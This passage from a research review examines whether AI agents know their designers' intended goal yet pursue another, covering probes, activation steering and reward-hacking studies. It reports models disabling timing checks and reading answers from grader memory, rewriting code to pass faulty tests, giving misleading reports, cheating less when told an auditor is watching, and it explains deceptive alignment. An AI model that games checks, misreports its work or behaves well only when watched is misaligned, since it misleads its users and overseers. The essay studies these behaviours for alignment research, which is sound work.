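This shortcut is weaker than CoinRun's. Going to the top right brings the agent near the cheese in training, but it still has to find the exact cell, so recognizing cheese helps it. Agents trained with the cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. Findings about the agent trained with a 5-by-5 region may therefore not apply to an agent whose target never moved in training.

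Mini and colleagues compared the two goals using mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. They excluded mazes with the cheese inside the training region. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In the other runs, it mostly went to the corner, but sometimes it reached neither target.

Its choices were fairly predictable. Logistic regression on three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was

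- farther from the top-right corner in a straight line
- more steps away from the decision square
- farther from the decision square in a straight line

The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the agent has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it, but they are more confident that the number of steps has an effect.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at these grids, they found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affect the agent's choices, they swapped activations between mazes:

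1. Run the network on one maze and note the likeliest action at the decision square.
2. Run it on a second maze and save the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on the first maze again with the saved activations in place, and check whether the likeliest action has changed.

Across 200 mazes, the agent's action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The walls differ in both conditions, so the 29-point gap reflects the position of the cheese. Even perfect control over the agent wouldn't change its action every time, because cheese in two different places can require the same first step.

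A second measurement gives weaker support. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and repeated the test with 11 randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a random place. But more than two thirds of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so they seem to carry other information too. The average also includes many corridor squares, where the agent has only one sensible move, which probably hides some of the effect at junctions.

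### Redirecting the maze agent

Mini and colleagues also wrote a false cheese location into the network. They set a single activation in one of the cheese-tracking channels to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take the direct path to each target. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t correct actions along the path:

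P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 across all targets, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. An agent that took the correct action with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% of the time, so these edits give limited control. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, so the old goal still influenced the agent.

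Mini and colleagues also changed the strength of the cheese signal. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the layer's activations while the agent ran made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. In many mazes, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two cells of the same position.

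Adding the cheese vector should roughly double the cheese signal in this layer, but it didn't make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. In the two-cue example, doubling the bird cue would raise its contribution from 2.20 to 4.40, enough to exceed the background's 2.94. A weak signal therefore doesn't seem to be why the agent sometimes ignores the cheese. The later layers may already respond as strongly as they can, or they may use the position of the cheese only in certain mazes.

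The results for the corner were similar. Adding a vector that represented an open path to the extreme top right drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't reduce the agent's tendency to go to the corner. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined the effects of both changes.

This evidence is much stronger than that from the CoinRun tests. The agent represents the location of the intended target, uses it to choose a route in many mazes, and goes elsewhere in others. However, the swapping results combine mazes where the agent normally reaches the cheese with mazes where it doesn't, so they don't show that the channels track the cheese equally well in both.

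### Language-model agents that act against what they represent

Designers can tell a language-model agent its goal in words, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from rewards. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

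The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs when the door was removed and the key was useless. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. The effect in these mazes was small, and the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. In mazes with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, where an indifferent agent would do so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that associations from training, such as the role of keys in games, compete with the goal in the prompt.

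In mazes without keys, a probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of each square from the same model's activations with about 70% accuracy, while a linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11-by-11 mazes. The first probe's estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest mazes. After the model finished its written reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activations by then mainly encoded the next move.

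Arghal and colleagues also checked the agent's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the map. They conclude that many errors reflect an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement could be due to chance. In open mazes, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so many wrong moves would match even a poor map. Consistent with this, agreement was highest in the more open mazes.

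The interventions don't confirm that the agent uses the information the probes found. They replaced the agent's activations with activations from mazes where the goal or the agent had moved. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not change the agent's choices. Only replacing them at all layers at once changed its choices, and only at the maze text or at the last position before the action.

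Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured the gap between information and action in terms of lost points. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B played repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed mix of moves. A linear probe estimated this mix from the model's hidden activations just before it chose an action. The researchers then calculated the action with the highest expected payoff according to the probe's estimate:

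best action = argmax_a Σ_b p(b) u(a, b)

Here p(b) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays b, and u(a, b) is the model's payoff from playing a against b. This action had a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play closed 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

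The probe may have computed some of the estimates itself. Sobotka and colleagues also trained linear predictors on the game history, without the language model. These did poorly on harder quantities, such as the opponent's type, but came close to the probe on the opponent's mix of moves, which can be estimated by little more than counting past moves. The model may therefore have stored the history without estimating the mix. The comparison still shows that the model played worse than it could have with the information it had.

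Steering tested more directly whether the models used these estimates. Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations to suggest a different opponent. In about 70% of trials, this moved the model's choices closer to how it plays against such an opponent, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20B in a poker game, the result was near chance. Writing the decoded estimates into the prompt changed the models' actions much more but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. So part of the problem was that the models struggled to turn a known estimate into a good move, which reflects limited capability rather than a different goal.

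A similar limit appears when a model writes out the right method and then doesn't follow it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma2 27B, a now outdated Google model, a set of buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button on its past rewards, plus a bonus for having been tried less often. The model identified the button with the highest score in 87% of its written calculations. But when the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (the figure in the paper's introduction is 64%).

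The model had learned the method it was supposed to use, but it wasn't clearly pursuing a different outcome. When it was made to try every button at the start, it did nearly as well as the algorithm. Fine-tuning smaller Gemma2 models with reinforcement learning also made them explore more and lose less reward.

### Models that recognise their own cheating

A model can pursue the wrong goal skilfully and still be able to report that its action isn't what the user wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent group that tests AI models, describes models getting high scores in ways the designers didn't intend. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. OpenAI's model o3 instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the timing check.

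METR then asked o3 10 times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its reward hacking was what the user wanted. Its ability to recognise the intended goal therefore varied between tasks.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, where instructions made little difference across 20 runs for each version of the prompt.

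| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each run counts for five percentage points, so the rows differ by only a few runs, which may be noise. But the high rates show that o3's behaviour wasn't due to a lack of information about what the user wanted. METR chose a task where cheating was common, but across its broader collection of software tasks, it found reward hacking in only 0.7% of o3's runs.

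These cases also differ from CoinRun in how much reward the agent gets. Langosco and colleagues point out that a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained for, while an agent that exploits a badly specified reward scores well. METR attributes o3's cheating to training that rewarded high scores, including some that o3 got by cheating. If so, the problem is the reward, not how the goal generalized. Either way, o3 can state the intended goal and still acts against it.

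METR asked its question only after o3 had produced its plan, so the answer doesn't show that o3 considered the user's intention while planning. Written reasoning gives some evidence of what models consider before they act. Rogero reports that newer models sometimes refer to an instruction not to cheat in their reasoning and then cheat anyway. But Rogero also cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman interprets this as a sign that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that describes its exploit openly may therefore not regard it as contrary to the user's wishes.

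*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that they are free to ignore. Two AI judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking, and a third model classified what the agent had written in each. In 291 runs (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 (16.6%), it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. These 113 runs fit the description of an agent that recognises the intended goal and acts against it. The 291 are ambiguous, because an agent can notice a shortcut without recognising that the user would object to it.

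A July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues, summarised by Rogero, came closer to an intervention. They fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users and developers want and what the automatic grader rewards, then tested the model where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its training progressed. Changing a model's beliefs about each party and observing its actions tests whether those beliefs guide its behaviour, which asking for its opinion afterwards cannot do.

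## Inferring that an agent knows the intended goal but does not pursue it

To say that an agent knows the intended goal but does not pursue it is to make four claims:

1. The relevant feature is decodable. A probe can tell, for example, where the coin is.
2. The agent's own computation can use the feature, so changing it inside the network can change what the agent does.
3. The agent represents the feature as what its designers intended, and not merely as a fact about the world.
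4. The agent acts on something else.

Behaviour can show that an agent acts on something other than the intended goal, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin. In classifiers, probes and last-layer retraining test whether a feature can be decoded, while grey backgrounds and interventions test whether it affects the output. None of these results is evidence about whether a network represents the bird as the feature it was intended to use.

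Two laboratories could train classifiers on the version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. One wants to classify birds and the other wants to classify backgrounds, but they would use the same images and labels. If they also used the same starting weights and the same order of images, they would end up with identical networks. Every probe, refitted layer and intervention would then give the same result in both laboratories, so nothing in the network could show which feature its designers intended.

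If the bird and the background don't match in some images, the labels contain evidence of what the designers want. A classifier can then give the bird more weight, but it has no obvious place other than that weight to record that the bird is the intended feature. It therefore makes little sense to say that such a network knows the bird is intended and follows the background anyway.

An agent that has only played CoinRun is in almost the same position. When the coin is always at the end of the level, a designer who wants the agent to get the coin would give almost the same rewards as one who wants it to reach the end. A language-model agent is different because it has learned from text what people want, and it usually receives an instruction too. Such an agent could know the intended goal, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

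### Internalising a goal and modelling it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that search for actions that serve an objective of their own, which may differ from the training objective. It distinguishes two ways such an agent can come to contain the training objective. Training may internalise it by changing the agent's own objective until the two match. Or the agent may only model it, as part of its picture of the world, while its own objective stays different.

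Training internalises an objective by changing the weights, whereas an agent that models an objective may learn about it from what it observes or reads. But a change to the weights doesn't show that the objective was internalised. Hubinger and colleagues point out in a footnote that weight changes can also build in information about the objective in other forms, such as an expectation about which tasks are likely. The distinction is even less clear for language models, because training on text puts descriptions of what people want into their weights.

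Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of an agent that knows the training objective without sharing it. The agent plays five rounds on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Only the first two rounds count as training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its objective to A. It therefore reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A in the first two rounds. An agent that knows these rules will go to A until training ends and then switch to B, which they call deceptive alignment.

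Deceptive alignment requires an agent to know the training objective, to have an objective of its own that extends beyond the next change to its weights, and to expect that the threat of such changes will eventually end. Evidence that an agent knows what training rewards therefore does not by itself show that the agent is deceptive. The CoinRun agent fails as soon as the coin is moved, and it needs no knowledge of its training to fail in this way.

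An agent that knows the training objective can also behave well. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "corrigible alignment" for the case where an agent's own objective points to its model of the training objective, so that it pursues whatever it believes that objective to be. A probe that reads the training objective from an agent's model of the world would succeed on both the corrigible agent and the deceptive one. The probe doesn't test whether the agent's objective points to that information, which is the difference between the two.

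In some agents, it is clear where to look for the objective. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that an agent plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, which has separate learned parts. One part estimates the current state from observations, a transition model predicts what each action would lead to, and a reward model estimates the reward in each predicted state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions and compares their predicted rewards.

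In an agent built like PlaNet, a probe for the coin could succeed on the state estimate whether or not the reward model assigns the coin any value. Ngo and colleagues note that if the reward model is biased, improving the transition model may only help the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. They also argue that an agent capable enough to understand what its developers want would not necessarily adopt that goal. Training selects goals that lead to low loss and goals that are easy to learn, but neither property makes a goal the intended one.

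Most agents don't have a labelled reward model. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question to what extent a single network trained by reinforcement learning has anything that plays the same role.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the general difficulty in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition. If a system represents that banks often deny loans to members of some group, it matters a great deal whether this is part of its model of the world or something it aims to bring about. Finding the concepts "loan" and "group" inside the system doesn't show which it is. Even a thermostat has both kinds of state in a thin sense, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. If a probe finds "70" inside a thermostat, that alone doesn't show whether 70 is the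 current temperature or the target.

To know the intended goal, an agent has to represent something like "the designers want the coin" as true, which is a belief about someone else's desire. It is not enough to find that the agent represents the coin, or even that it values the coin, because that would show what the agent wants and not what it believes its designers want.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

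*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a probe appears to read from a coding agent whether the user wants a given change to the code.

- **Accuracy:** the probe's readings should mostly be true where the agent can be expected to know the answer.
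- **Coherence:** if the probe indicates that the user wants the test file left alone, it should also indicate that the user does not want it edited.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the belief should work across subjects, and not only for the kind of task on which researchers trained the probe.
- **Use:** the agent should rely on the state, in the role that a belief plays, when it works out what to do.

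A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any practical data set. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe for what the user wants could have the same flaw and give similar readings for a request and its opposite.

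Use is the hardest criterion to check, because what a model does depends on both its beliefs and whatever else drives it. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a model that aims to tell the truth and also one that aims to deceive, though the two will behave quite differently. An agent that ignores the intended goal doesn't use its belief about that goal to achieve it, but it may use the belief for something else, such as deciding what to leave out of a report.

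Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, offer evidence of this kind. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no solution that followed the specification could pass all five. For example, a function for detecting palindromes was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test passed only if the function rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

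Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 episodes, usually by rewriting their code to satisfy the faulty test. Two AI judges read the reasoning and final report from each of these 467.

| What both judges found | Share of cheating episodes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning recognised that the test contradicted the specification | 97% |
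| Reasoning considered whether a grader or auditor would notice | 35% |
| Reasoning called the approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating | 34% |
| Reasoning recognised the conflict, but the report was silent or misleading about it | 34% |

The 97% is evidence that the agents knew the test and the specification disagreed, but it doesn't establish that they knew which one the user cared about. In one episode, DeepSeek V4 Pro described the tests as "the source of truth" in its reasoning. The 34% of episodes in which agents mentioned hacking or cheating in their reasoning come closer to showing that the agents believed the user would object. The misleading reports do too, because an agent has little reason to hide something it thinks the user would welcome.

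In *BAITBENCH*, the share of reward-hacking runs in which the agent showed awareness depends heavily on how awareness is defined. The agent explicitly questioned its method in only about one in six of these runs, but it showed at least some awareness, on the broadest definition, in 92.4%. A claim that agents "knew" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the definition.

The models also differed in how they responded to a note saying that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 episodes without the note and in 26 of 60 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%. These drops are consistent with the models representing their cheating as something an auditor would reject, but the note might also have hinted that the specification mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned detection far more often in its reasoning when given the note, but it cheated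 about as often. The comparisons between models were exploratory, and in the preregistered test, the note's effect across the five models was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

An agent can also have knowledge that isn't active when it acts. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given time. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical workplace dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 programming episodes. Where the judges classified its reasons for rejecting the shortcut, those reasons were mostly moral. Its answers to the dilemmas are evidence of a disposition, but only its activations or reasoning during the programming tasks could show that the knowledge was active when it cheated.

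Harding proposed another criterion, that a state counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent, so that representation can explain an agent's success and misrepresentation can explain its failure. *Representation in large language models* rejects this requirement because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. For example, an agent that knows the goal but ignores it represents the goal correctly and still fails, so the explanation has to include what the agent does with the representation.

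### Five hypotheses and what they predict

When an agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal, at least five hypotheses about the intended feature could be true, and they lead to different predictions. For an agent, last-layer retraining means fitting a new action layer on levels where the intended goal and the shortcut call for different actions.

| The intended feature is ... | Probe | Last-layer retraining | Changing the feature inside the network | A little corrective training |
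|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No better than on an untrained network | Fails | No consistent effect | Slow, because the agent has to learn the feature |
| Present but unconnected | Succeeds | Succeeds | No effect on scores or actions | Fast |
| Connected but outvoted | Succeeds | Succeeds | Scores shift, and actions change where the rival cue is weak | Fast |
| Known as a fact but not as the goal | Succeeds | Succeeds | Actions change where the fact matters to the agent's own goal | Fast |
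| Known as the goal and not pursued | Succeeds | Succeeds | Actions change where the fact matters to the agent's own goal | Fast, but perhaps only while the agent expects correction |

The predictions for retraining depend on the feature still being represented in the layer that the new action layer takes as input, and on having enough suitable examples to fit that action layer.

Probes, retraining and corrective training mostly distinguish an absent feature from the other four cases. Interventions on the feature can also show whether it is connected. In the maze-solving agent, changing the internal cheese signal changed the agent's route, which rules out a feature that is absent or unconnected. The result doesn't distinguish an agent that knows where the cheese is from one that also knows its designers wanted it to get the cheese. Given how the agent learned, it is much more plausible that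 it knows only where the cheese is.

To test whether an agent knows the intended goal, and not just where the cheese is, an experimenter has to leave the cheese in place and change the agent's representation of what its designers want. The fine-tuning of o3 on statements about what users want and what graders reward comes closest to this. An agent with no representation of anyone's wishes should not respond to such a change. An agent that knows the intended goal but disregards it might keep the same aim and change only what it reports, or how it behaves when it expects someone to check.

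Both hypotheses can be true of one agent, since "outvoted" describes a mechanism and "known as the goal" describes what the agent represents. Ngo and colleagues allow for agents that have learned several goals, some intended and some not, which interact much like conflicting drives in people. Such an agent may act on the intended goal in familiar situations and on an unintended one in new situations, in which case "does not pursue it" would be too strong.

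### An illustrative update

How far a successful probe should move an observer depends on how often probes succeed when the agent does not know the goal. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* sets out the same problem for brain scans, where researchers see activity in some region and infer a mental process. This is called reverse inference, and Bayes' theorem gives its strength. For an agent, the formula is

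P(knows | probe succeeds) = P(probe succeeds | knows) × P(knows) / P(probe succeeds)

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that an agent knows the intended goal. Probes succeed on 95% of agents that know it and 80% of those that don't. The 80% rate is high because a probe can succeed on an agent that knows only the fact, on one that never reads the feature, and sometimes on an untrained network. The observer then runs an intervention aimed at what the agent represents as intended. The result is positive for 80% of agents that know the goal and 20% of those that don't.

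| Evidence so far | Calculation | Probability that the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
| Probe succeeds | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) | 54% |
| Intervention also succeeds | (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) | 83% |

The probe succeeds on 95% of agents that know the intended goal, but it changes the observer's probability by only four percentage points. The intervention accounts for nearly all of the change, and would have raised the probability from 50% to 80% on its own.

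A failed probe would have been more informative. It would have lowered the probability to 20%, because the probe fails on only 5% of agents that know the intended goal, compared with 20% of those that don't. But this relies on a very good probe. If the probe failed on 40% of agents that know the goal and 50% of those that don't, a failure would lower the probability only to 44%.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests are independent among agents that know and among agents that don't. But interventions often use the direction that a probe found. If the intervention can succeed only where the probe has succeeded, a positive probe adds no evidence beyond a positive intervention, and the answer is 80% instead of 83%.

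The prior matters more. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the prior in a reverse inference depends on the task. For an agent that has only seen CoinRun levels in which the coin marks the end, a prior of 1% might be too high, and the same two positive results would raise it only to about 5%. For a language model with the goal written in its prompt, a prior of 90% would rise to 98%.

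An intervention on the feature alone would not justify the 80% and 20%. Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the five hypotheses a probability of 20%. If a perfect probe and a perfect intervention on the coin's position then rule out the hypotheses that the feature is absent or unconnected, the remaining three each have a probability of one third. Repeating the experiment with more levels, better probes and stronger interventions on the coin would not change these probabilities.

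### Whether decodability is the agent's knowledge or the observer's achievement

One argument for attributing knowledge starts from the idea that to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that on such theories, probe results are directly relevant to whether a language model has mental representations. Its main example is a model that learned to play the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

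Another argument relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, as it does for people but not for apples. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies this view to language models that introduce new names and use them to refer to things. It argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than implementation details do, and that for an interpretationist this is direct evidence that the models have them.

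*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes a similar argument about cheating in games. In their reasoning, the models acknowledged the rules and dismissed legitimate alternatives before they cheated, and a model that cheated once almost always cheated again. This makes it unlikely that the cheating was accidental. Repetition is weaker evidence that the models knew the cheating was unwelcome, because an agent that wrongly believed cheating was allowed would also repeat it.

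The opposing view is that a successful probe shows only what an observer can extract from a system. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if researchers can decode information from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They argue that even a linear classifier will use any information that distinguishes the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one brain-scanning study, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1, an early visual area, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would have wrongly suggested that V1 was the motion area.

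Failure to decode a feature doesn't reliably show that the feature is absent, either. In one area of the macaque brain, recordings from single cells show a strong representation of face identity, but decoding from brain scans failed to detect it.

Part of this criticism applies less to artificial networks. Brain scans average over many cells, so a decoder may pick up quirks of the scan, while a probe reads the actual activations. Researchers can also edit those activations, whereas neuroscientists generally cannot edit the brain activity they scan. But a probe on exact activations can still use any information that helps it predict the labels, just as a decoder can, as the control tasks with random labels showed.

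In their maze experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations from after the model's written reasoning, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This decoder had two layers, and a four-layer decoder did worse. If the decoders had been solving the maze themselves, the larger one should have done better, so the result supports the view that the plan was already in the agent's activations.

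Averaged over maze sizes, about 87% of the agent's moves were right for the real maze, but only 82.5% were right for the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from its activations with a probe. If the map were a faithful copy of what the agent acted on, the moves should have fitted it at least as well as they fitted the real maze. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the goal and the agent, but accepting more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

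Ritchie and colleagues still see a use for decoding, but they want researchers to connect the structure of the activity to behaviour through a plausible model of how the system uses it, not just a correlation. A study they describe suggests a useful comparison for agents. While people judged shapes, researchers could decode the shape's category from early visual areas on both correct and incorrect trials, but from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, only on correct trials. The later area is therefore a better candidate for what guided the answers.

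For an agent, this means probing the runs in which it pursues the intended goal separately from those in which it doesn't. If the probe fails only when the agent doesn't pursue the goal, the agent probably lost track of the feature in those runs. If the probe works equally well in both, the agent may have known the intended goal and not pursued it. But the early visual areas show the same pattern, so the probe may have found information at a stage that later processing doesn't use properly. An intervention would still be needed to decide between these two explanations.

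Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively, whether from behaviour or from activations. A mouse that runs to cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each description can be refined indefinitely, and they see no general way to tell which one is the mouse's goal. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits the system.

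This objection matters less for CoinRun than for Ozer and Nti's programming tasks. In CoinRun, an experimenter can move the coin elsewhere and show that the agent follows the end of the level more than the coin, without finding the one true description of its goal. In the programming tasks, the instructions mentioned both the specification and the tests, so one has to decide what the intended goal was before asking whether the agent knew it.

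### What a cheap repair reveals

If a small amount of correction makes an agent pursue the intended goal, the agent probably already represented the relevant feature, and the correction only changed which feature it used. A few hundred balanced images were enough to fix the last layer of a Waterbirds classifier but far too few to train the same network from scratch. Similarly, instructing a model to follow the specification works only if the model can already tell what the specification requires.

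Ozer and Nti tested such a repair. They reran the programming tasks with a short added instruction that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it. Five of the seven models had cheated in 88% of comparable episodes without this instruction. With it, no model cheated in any of the 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. All the models were evidently able to do what the user wanted.

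The result doesn't show why five of them hadn't done so before. Perhaps they had misjudged which instruction took priority, so they didn't know the intended goal and learned it from the addition. Or they may have aimed to get their work accepted, whatever the user preferred. The addition also included the sentence "Reporting such a conflict is an acceptable outcome", so an agent that cared only about acceptance no longer had a reason to cheat. Both kinds of agent would cheat before the addition and stop after it.

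A version of the experiment in which honesty lowers the score could distinguish an agent that had only misjudged whether the specification had priority from one that aims at the score. The instructions might say that the specification has priority, but that any submission with a failing test scores zero. The first agent should still follow the specification, while the second should go back to cheating. METR's tests of o3 come closer to this, and instructions not to cheat made little difference there, though the models and tasks were different.

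Corrective training is even less informative about an agent's motives than an instruction, because it changes the behaviour used to infer them. In the example with corners A and B, an agent that already models the training objective could comply at once, faster than one that has to learn what its designers want. Hubinger and colleagues add that once an agent complies for its own reasons, training puts little further pressure on its objective, so the objective may not change. Rapid improvement would look the same in an agent that had adopted the intended goal.

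Researchers can also try to directly change what drives an agent. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories without cheating to find a direction they call "task badness" in the activations of three language models. Activation along this direction rises as failures accumulate. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less on programming tasks, and worked better than steering against desperation or against the impossibility of the task.

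When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted more of the direction, the model mistook failing tests for passing ones. The direction therefore affects what the agent registers about its own progress. A milder form of the same change could explain some of the drop in cheating, which otherwise looks like the result of weakening the agent's reason to cheat while leaving its knowledge intact. In GPT-OSS, the state distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it seems to track how badly the task is going more than any inclination to cheat.
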